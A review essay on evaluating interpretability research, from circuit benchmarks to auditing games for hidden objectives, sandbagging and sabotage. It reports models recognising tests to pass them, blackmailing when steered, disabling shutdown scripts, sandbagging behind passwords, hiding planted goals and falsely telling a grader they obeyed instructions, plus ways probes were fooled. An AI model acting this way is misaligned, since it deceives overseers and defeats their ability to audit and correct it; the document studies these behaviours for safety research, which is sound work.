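Miller and colleagues give an example from a Tracr model that outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that were "x". One connection carries only information about positions, which is the same for every string. Replacing its activation with one from another string therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. But if the activation is replaced with zeros, the position information is lost and the connection turns out to be essential.

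An earlier comparison graded three circuit-finding methods against an answer key based on zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated resample ablation. None scored perfectly. Miller and colleagues adapted the three methods to work on single connections and regraded them against a key based on resample ablation. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly on both Tracr models studied. The earlier low scores had come largely from the mismatch between the methods and the key.

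InterpBench needs similar care because its own evaluation keeps or removes whole components, while many methods select individual connections. Geng and colleagues found that copying the connections listed for a built-in circuit could leave out part of what its components do. For one model, they had to expand the list from 30 connections to 587 before the circuit gave the same outputs as in InterpBench's own evaluation.

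Their results also show that a high behavioural score is weak evidence that a method has found the real mechanism. On all ten InterpBench models, circuits found with integrated gradients reproduced the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the built-in circuit did. On one model, the average was 100% for the circuits found with integrated gradients and 97.8% for the built-in circuit. The built-in circuit is already the whole mechanism, so the extra 2.2 points must come from something else.

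Zach Furman described a deeper limitation of tests with known answers in an exchange with one of InterpBench's creators. The creator thought researchers could improve InterpBench step by step until its models were realistic enough.

Furman replied that if benchmark designers train a model realistically, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, he said, the training method or the algorithm may be unrealistic. He didn't think this made the problem unsolvable.

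The results on misranking give Furman some support. On the tasks from ordinary language models, 18.0% of the pairs from the four circuit-finding methods were misranked, compared with 8.7% on InterpBench, both with resampling. The two sets also differ in their tasks and circuits, so realism may not be the cause. Still, anyone who had checked faithfulness only on InterpBench would have trusted that measure too much.

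### Using several measures at once

One response to flawed scores is to report more of them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a software library called CircuitKIT that runs six checks on a circuit:

- whether it preserves the behaviour when activations from an altered prompt replace those outside it
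- whether it still works when zeros or averages replace everything else
- whether the same method finds a similar circuit from a different sample
- whether its score holds up when the prompts change, for example through rewording
- whether it beats random circuits of the same size
- whether it also works on a related task, such as a two-sentence version of the Mary and John task

An optional seventh check repeats the search for a circuit and measures whether changing the model with each new circuit has a consistent effect. The library also labels a faithfulness score invalid when its denominator is close to zero, instead of printing an enormous number.

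These checks would catch several of the problems described above. A researcher who saw a high score with averages and a low one with zeros would know that the result depends on the replacement. But the checks aren't independent, since Seth and colleagues use the same faithfulness formula for the first two and recommend a version of it for some uses of the sixth. Geng and colleagues found that all three faithfulness formulas gave the worse circuit the higher score in about 8% of their comparisons between circuits from the four methods on the hand-studied tasks.

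The stability check also needs interpretation, because Makou and colleagues' results show that two circuits can share few connections and still compute the same thing. Six separate results don't produce a ranking, so a leaderboard's organisers would have to weight the checks, and entrants could then optimise for the weighted total.

### Making the measures stricter

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should aim to fully understand neural networks, and says the field has good ways to track its progress. He accepts that every current measure has flaws, but thinks researchers should keep using them and replace a measure with a stricter one when they find a flaw in it. He compares this with research on AI capabilities, which has advanced quickly although nobody has a precise definition of general intelligence.

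He proposes two kinds of strict test. For features, researchers would write an explanation of when each feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. For circuits, he favours causal scrubbing, which replaces activations throughout the model with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the change shouldn't matter.

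According to Gao, researchers are in no danger of running out of such tests. The strictest measures they can think of give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so they have to use weaker ones for now. Progress means doing well on increasingly strong measures.

Gao's own team, for example, trained new models in which most connections are zero and found circuits with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, the individual numbers that an attention head handles. By comparison, the circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. The new circuits also passed a somewhat harder test, in which averages over general training text replaced everything outside the circuit. Those averages don't reveal that the prompt belongs to a particular task, so the circuit has to account for more of the behaviour. Gao concedes that the comparison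 is imperfect, because his team built models that are easier to interpret rather than explaining an existing one.

A measure on which every method scores zero can't rank anything, so a leaderboard has to use a weaker one. Gao also sees a problem with incentives, since a researcher who adopts a stricter measure may do a lot of work for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. He proposes that the field value rigour more highly. A leaderboard could help by requiring everyone to use the stricter measure, but its organisers would have to replace the measure regularly and accept that old and new scores are no longer comparable.

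One reader of Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, since a person can't take in all the detail in a large model. The reader also pointed out that even approximate explanations are hard to defend when some attention heads take over from others and some work against the right answer. If the reader is right, stricter measures will keep showing how incomplete the explanations are, but no method will get a perfect score.

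Another option is to demand complete explanations of much smaller models. *AlgZoo*, which appeared in January 2026, presents models that nobody had yet interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. GPT-2 small has at least 78,000 times as many. A researcher can look at every parameter in a model that small, so a gap in the explanation is harder to miss, but success wouldn't show whether the same approach works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

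## What did the 2025 push for safety-relevant tests propose?

Gao would fix flawed measures of understanding by making them stricter. Other researchers would rather test whether an explanation helps with a problem outside interpretability, ideally one that matters for safety. Casper called for such tests in 2023. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, was calling for them too.

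### Early calls for usefulness

Casper told the podcast AXRP (2023) that safety researchers devoted most of their interpretability work to basic understanding. He wanted more engineering applications alongside basic research, both to produce useful tools and to help show whether the field was making progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris, Neel Nanda and others discussed the same concern later that year in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. One participant wanted researchers to use mechanistic interpretability for something useful and compare the result with other methods. This participant was willing to support methods that were not yet competitive, as a government might subsidise a young industry, provided that someone eventually made the comparison.

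The participants also disagreed about how much of a model researchers need to explain. A version of loss recovered measures this by replacing part of the model with the explanation, on a scale where a crude predictor scores 0% and the original model scores 100%. GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4 on a scale like this, although GPT-4 can do far more. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore score 90% while covering only abilities that raise no safety concerns.

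Another participant replied that the dangerous difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might lie in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 succeeds, so researchers might not have to explain everything else. The overall percentage can't show whether this is true, but a test on a specific dangerous behaviour might.

In 2025 Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that solving practical problems is a good way to check whether a finding is real. If an insight lets its discoverers solve a problem that nobody else can, even a toy problem, they have evidence that it isn't an illusion. A circuit that scores well only because of how someone replaced the activations around it is unlikely to help anyone solve such a problem.

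Marks's test depends on what other methods can do, so the choice of problem matters. In a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he argued that standard machine learning is better suited to problems people can readily detect from a model's behaviour, and that interpretability has better prospects when the behaviour looks fine but something may still be wrong.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of the field, and Laura Hiscott called the quest for mechanistic interpretability misguided, partly because modern AI models may be too complex to have explanations short enough for a person to understand.

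### Potts's reply to the sceptics

In August 2025, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answered the argument from complexity and five other sceptical views in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), which he wrote for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. This is a reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence that present methods will succeed, and Potts accepts that they may not.

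He has better evidence that interpretability has improved AI systems. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace a network's output to parts of its input and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Later, researchers discovered induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, and used the discovery to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

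Potts also counts less formal analysis as interpretability. For example, researchers studied how transformers represent the positions of words and found better ways to encode those positions, which helped models handle much longer texts. But if interpretability includes all careful study of a network, its successes do less to defend the particular methods that MIB ranks.

Potts found the objection about safety hardest to answer. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began giving users extreme flattery. People noticed this in its answers, traced the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit responsible for the flattery or used the model's activations. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to cite.

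Flattery was an unpromising problem for interpretability by Marks's standard, because anyone could see it in the answers. But Potts would also start with behaviour if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, relying in the near term on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would invest seriously in interpretability for the longer term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise.

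### A model that recognised its tests

A behavioural test did fail within two months. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in scenarios where a model could misbehave and found that the misbehaviour rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is the main example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025.

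Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with the problem by steering. They took a contrastive pair, two prompts that differ mainly in one respect, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a vector for evaluation awareness. When they subtracted this vector from Sonnet 4.5's activations during the tests, its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector from a single pair of prompts, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

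The 8% is how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in a set of test scenarios, not in ordinary use, and the Google DeepMind team considers today's alignment tests highly contrived. The steering also only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate might have been different if Sonnet 4.5 had been wholly unaware.

The team also notes that subtracting the vector might have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. This could happen if Sonnet 4.5 would never misbehave outside a test, but the vector also carries some concept related to misalignment. The team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check. One control would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. That could rule out general damage from steering, but not a misalignment-related concept in the vector.

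Lindsey's findings with other vectors make the result harder to interpret. Several of them completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it might be in a test, but did not lead it to blackmail. The model may still have recognised the test without mentioning it. Or it may have stopped recognising the test and behaved well anyway, in which case the vectors that led to blackmail did more than stop the model from recognising the test.

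Researchers therefore can't just pick the vector that produces the most misbehaviour. The Google DeepMind team warns that this would be "actively bad", because the search would favour vectors that make a model misbehave whatever it believes about its situation. Researchers can adjust the steering until it suppresses evaluation awareness, but they mustn't use the misbehaviour rate they are trying to measure to tune it. A leaderboard that ranked steering methods by how much hidden misbehaviour they exposed would encourage researchers to make this mistake.

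### From a safety goal to a proxy task

In the DeepMind team's procedure, researchers start with a reason to think their work could help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They then choose a safety goal based on that reason, which the team calls a North Star. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, the reason is that people will need to judge how well aligned future models are, and the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested.

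Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers next choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Here the task is to suppress a behaviour that depends on evaluation awareness in a current model. The team considers a proxy good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error in SAEs fails this test, because nobody could say how low the error had to be or what an SAE with that error could do.

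A proxy can meet the criterion and still mislead. These are three of the team's examples:

| Safety goal | Proxy task | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future models from acting differently when tested | Suppress evaluation awareness in a current model | The steering may itself cause the misbehaviour |
| Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Plant a goal in a model and have other researchers look for it | Researchers may find it by searching the training data for suspicious documents |
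| Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies in natural settings, such as a model denying that it faked a test | The apparent lies may not be deliberate, or a detector may catch only explicit plans to lie |

The team would rather wait to choose proxies for some goals. For example, future models might reason in vectors instead of words, and detecting deception in them could be extremely important, but the team thinks too little is known about such models to choose a useful proxy now.

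Once the researchers have a task, they try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). They develop more complex methods only if these fail.

The team's own study of Gemini 2.5 Pro ended at this step. Gemini was working through maths problems after being told it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Gemini's chain of thought suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, since it couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When the researchers added that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations. Palisade, another group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted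 even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

In another project, two researchers whom the team supervised did need a new method, because they wanted to control what a model learns when every training example contains a misleading cue, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the parts of the activations that represented unwanted concepts. The method can also prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers changed datasets along the way but kept the same goal and kind of task.

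Researchers have to check throughout a project that the proxy still tracks the goal because, as the team acknowledges, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). The team recommends that researchers look for flaws in their own results, test on different data, and change the proxy if it has drifted. The main criticism in *Balancing rigor and utility*, a largely favourable review, is that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice the drift.

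The work on Sonnet 4.5 began with a question rather than this procedure. According to the Google DeepMind team, Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and then found that it blackmailed more. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for confirming a finding but not particularly helpful for discovering one.

The DeepMind team allows projects in which researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they found. The team attributes the success of Lindsey's group partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which most researchers don't have. The Sonnet 4.5 example is thus better evidence for testing discoveries on safety problems than for choosing the problem in advance.

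### Proxy tasks and leaderboards

A proxy task belongs to a single project, so its researchers can change it halfway through or abandon it. But MIB's designers fixed the tasks, models and scoring rules so that everyone's results would be comparable. They also included GPT-2 small. The DeepMind team says models this small differ so much from the most advanced ones that researchers may end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

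Researchers who choose their own tasks lose much of this comparability. If one team suppresses evaluation awareness with a steering vector and another finds a hidden goal with an SAE, the two results don't show which method is better. Baselines partly solve this, since each team can show whether its method beat prompting or a probe on its own task. But outsiders can't always repeat the comparison. For example, Lindsey's team compared SAEs with steering on Sonnet 4.5, whose activations only Anthropic can access.

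If researchers can change tasks, they can again report results selectively, which worried advocates of benchmarks. For example, a team can drop a task on which its favourite method lost. The DeepMind team also allows researchers to choose the task after making the discovery. A task chosen this way is likely to suit the discovery, so a prediction made beforehand would be more convincing.

Public tests are also easier for outsiders to check. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could examine the leading entry on MIB because its circuits and the scoring code were public. Chanin could likewise show that two of SAEBench's metrics were unreliable. Flaws in a private proxy task may go unnoticed unless the researchers who chose it look for them.

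The Google DeepMind team welcomes shared datasets and software for important proxy tasks. It also accepts repeated small improvements on a task once the standard methods have fallen short, provided researchers take precautions against overfitting. Several teams could therefore adopt the same proxy task, as AuditBench lets them do for hidden behaviours. This would restore some comparability between their results, but it would also give them more reason to optimise for the score.

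### Actionability as a shared standard

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want evaluation criteria shared across the field. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they define actions as decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They place work on two scales, one for how precisely it specifies an action and one for how well the researchers have tested whether the action helps.

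Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John circuit is at the low end of both scales, although Orgad and colleagues consider such groundwork essential. Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit of Claude is at the high end of both.

The proposal draws partly on a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For 21.8% of the papers submitted, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough. One complaint is a low threshold, but researchers had chosen to submit these papers to a workshop on actionability.

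Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", by which they mean comparing interpretability methods only with one another. A researcher who uses an SAE to make a model refuse harmful requests should also try a carefully written prompt and a small amount of finetuning. If these work as well, the SAE adds nothing of practical value, however well it ranks among interpretability methods. AxBench makes this comparison, but MIB's leaderboards don't.

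Beating a baseline is only one of their criteria for methods that change what a model does. The explanation should also identify components that cause the behaviour, and it should hold for other random seeds, inputs and models. Changing those components should leave unrelated abilities intact. The causal requirement is a form of faithfulness, so it can run into the problems with replaced activations that Geng and colleagues found. But a method that also has to beat prompting can't succeed on an inflated faithfulness score alone.

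Other criteria apply when people use explanations to make decisions. Researchers should measure whether the explanations help people decide better or faster, whether people understand them, and whether they stay consistent when the case changes slightly. An accurate explanation can fail to meet these criteria. For example, a radiologist needs to know whether an AI system relied on medically relevant features, and a list of important layers won't show that. For regulators, Orgad and colleagues would ask whether a method makes monitoring and reducing risks cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment.

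The DeepMind team's priority is making AGI go well, while Orgad and colleagues value any improvement that serves human users. One of their examples comes from robotics, where researchers identified which demonstrations were harming a robot's training and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. In another example, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Potts had similarly advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Some safety researchers object that work on performance is dual use, since an insight that improves today's models could also help developers build more dangerous ones.

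Orgad and colleagues are closer to the advocates of leaderboards than the DeepMind team is. They think mainstream machine learning benefits from requiring new methods to show gains on established tests, and they welcome AxBench and MIB as steps towards fair comparison. But their own criteria would be hard to turn into a single ranking, because an engineer, a doctor and a regulator could reasonably prefer different methods.

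### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change during 2026. Lindsey reported in December that the team now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The DeepMind team had wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and it especially valued results in the next two to five.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that simpler methods may stop working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but it will become a weaker baseline if models do more of their reasoning internally. Interpretability methods could then become the best option even if they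 haven't improved.

Lindsey also points to ways models have already misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team has put a lot of work into investigating such incidents. Investigators can see what a model did, but they often also need to know what it was "thinking" at the time or what in its situation led to the decision.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one tool for finding out, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two language models: the first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, much as it does for an SAE, but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

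Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, researchers had to decide which concept to look for before they could steer against it. The new tool can suggest concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

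Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

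## Do safety-relevant tasks measure progress on safety better?

Tasks built around safety problems avoid one fault of the benchmarks that grade circuits, which is that a high faithfulness score won't help anyone find a hidden goal. But investigators can succeed at these tasks for reasons that won't apply to a real model. Auditing games show this most clearly, because researchers have rerun one game from 2025 with different tools and different access to the training data.

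### The 2025 auditing game

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have the objective of giving whatever answers reward models would rate highly. Reward models grade answers during training in place of human judges. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the training had two stages. The first used fake documents about an invented academic paper, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. Some of these were harmless, such as higher ratings for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as lower ratings for answers that tell people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

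Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Because it lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show whether the successful teams needed one or both.

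Anthropic's researchers found clues to the model's objective in several ways. Some SAE features related to that objective were active even when the model answered innocent questions. Another method, which needed no access to activations, was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The model had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, so the simulated user sometimes revealed it.

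Google DeepMind's interpretability team praised the game but doubted that success would carry over to finding a real hidden goal, because some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for the small share of obviously suspicious documents. A goal that arose by accident might not come from any such documents.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding it. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

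The agents' results with SAEs support DeepMind's suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The agents may have been using the first SAE to search the documents indirectly.

### The same game without the training data

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this shortcut when they tested their natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. They trained it and an SAE only on generic text, and in some runs they gave the auditing agent no training data to search. To win, the agent had to show that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models. Agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less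 than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

This is better evidence about interpretability than the original game, though the tool wasn't wholly independent of the fake documents, because its training began from a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from them. The result also depended on which layer's activations the tool read. The output of a version trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

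The choice of score also mattered. The tool helped agents identify the objective behind the habits but did not help them find significantly more of the habits, so a game scored by the number of habits found would have shown little benefit. When agents could search the text that contained the fake documents, many looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately, so they had little need for the new tool.

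### AuditBench's 56 models

Testing a tool on one planted objective can't show whether it works on others. *AuditBench* covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. It plants each one in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, training the model on either conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it, then using a milder or stricter method to stop it from confessing. The second step was necessary because the models trained on documents at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts. The stricter method reduced this to about 2%.

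The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. The results below are averages over all the models, with 16 investigations of each.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
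| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the agent began, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only what the model writes. A second AI model generated many varied prompts for each tool, and without these prompts the tools were no better than ordinary chat.

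The white-box tools, which use activations, did worse than the best black-box ones. On the easiest models, trained on documents and mildly discouraged from confessing, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four points. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone, eight times with an SAE, and 15 times with each of two of the best black-box tools.

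Part of the black-box tools' lead also came from how the behaviours were planted. Raw text completion succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents, probably because it led them to produce text like those documents. On models trained on conversations and strictly discouraged from confessing, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

A tool may also score low because of the investigator using it. In one case, SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, closely related to the planted habit of writing code that only passes the tests, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and missed the habit. Steering models towards honesty made them produce false confessions, which the agent then pursued. AuditBench therefore scores a tool together with one particular investigator, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

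### When some of the models are innocent

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, and the agent gets ten guesses, so it loses nothing by making false accusations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), false alarms did count as mistakes. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but behaved oddly in ways meant to arouse suspicion.

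The investigators had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one model correctly, but they missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger on many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, and the investigators couldn't tell when to trust them.

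In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The investigators got two of five classifications right. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution before a test, since it can remove sandbagging that nobody has detected.

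SAEs and several other methods looked promising when the teams tried them after the game. By then everyone knew the answers, and Taylor and colleagues don't treat these results as strong evidence that the investigators could have won.

### Interpretability in real audits

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a shortened version of its own pre-release audit in a blind game. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two models without sabotage training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit run, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the models. The auditor classified all five correctly. The automated reports and scores alone exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two went unnoticed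 among thousands of transcripts.

This tested a real audit procedure with a definition of success fixed in advance, but the auditor relied on the models' behaviour rather than their activations. The evidence for interpretability tools in real audits comes from case studies.

The best example began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had inferred early on, from very slight cues, that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. The researchers could therefore confirm the cause without relying on the tool that produced the descriptions, so success meant more than producing a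 plausible description.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to judge. The model had instructions to avoid macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one and added a line to its script declaring that it hadn't. The tool described Claude as trying to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone reading the script could see that the declaration was false, so the tool added only a claim about the motive, which is much harder to verify.

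Auditors have kept using the tool. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that in the audit of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. None of these audits compared auditors who had the tool with auditors who didn't. They show that the tool can supply useful leads, but not how often those leads are wrong or how many problems it misses.

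### How a task drifts from its purpose

Investigators may find a planted behaviour more easily than one that arose during ordinary training. *AuditBench* warns that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while real misalignment might be more diffuse. Planted behaviours could also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models never had to reason in writing about when to fail. A model that came to sandbag for its own reasons might write out that reasoning, which would reveal the sandbagging. In either case, the success rate on planted behaviours is a poor estimate of the rate on natural ones.

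Detectors can also learn the quirks of one dataset. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives strategically. In the sandbagging game, the team that prepared the models exploited a similar weakness by training models that weren't sandbagging to use double negatives, which set off the probes. An opponent looking for this kind of fault can reveal it, but new test data from the same source wouldn't.

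Finally, a task may stop being a useful test as models improve. Bazzani and Mossing wanted to test whether activation descriptions could reveal knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a text's historical period or its author's age or native language. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, which leaves less room for descriptions to improve accuracy. An auditor of a stronger model would need harder questions, and results on the old ones might not carry over.

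### Explanations that nobody can check

Activation-to-text tools are the hardest case, because a tool may help an auditor win even though nobody can tell whether its explanation is true. Researchers score the descriptions by how well the tool can rebuild the activation from them:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8. Scores in this range mean that a description contains enough information to rebuild much of the activation, but individual statements in it can still be false. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, one tool correctly identified the topic but named a source that the text didn't mention.

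*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested individual statements by reversing them and checking whether the reconstruction changed. On a released tool for a Qwen model, the test supported only about 2% of the prominent specific claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from their own tool's descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. They therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens instead of relying on isolated details.

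Even a description that singles out one activation may contain little information about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an earlier tool whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

Another worry is that the tool merely rewrites the text the model is processing. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests the tool on models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The tool's descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The tool can't have copied the word from the model's answers, though it might have guessed it from the hints.

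Training for a better reconstruction score can make the tool less useful to auditors. Bazzani and Mossing found that results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a text's historical period or the method behind a maths answer. Rewarding true statements throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, so Bazzani and Mossing used that reward only briefly at the end.

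In May 2026 a critic used activation-to-text tools to argue that pragmatic interpretability is a trap. In the critic's view, researchers do the extra work of studying activations, but others judge them against methods that skip it. Research then continues if it improves a safety metric, whether or not it teaches anyone how the model works. The critic thought activation-to-text tools could fail both to explain the model and to improve safety, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and a monitor built on the tool might report thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

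The best reply to the critic is that a warning can be useful without a full explanation of the mechanism. In the Russian case, the researchers needed only a hint about where to look, and they found the answer by checking the training data. If the hint had been wrong, they would have lost some time. This supports using the tool as a source of hypotheses, but the critic is right that the tool's statements aren't evidence on their own.

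Researchers can sometimes test a description of a model's activation by intervening on the model. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers earned a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. This suggests that the description captured something Claude was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the experiment did not appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

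Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm, because nobody can observe what a model believes. The tool found signs of it on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when researchers steered Claude towards thinking it was in a test, and tended to become rarer when prompts were more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. That would be enough to compare two versions of a test, but it doesn't establish that the description matches what Claude was thinking.

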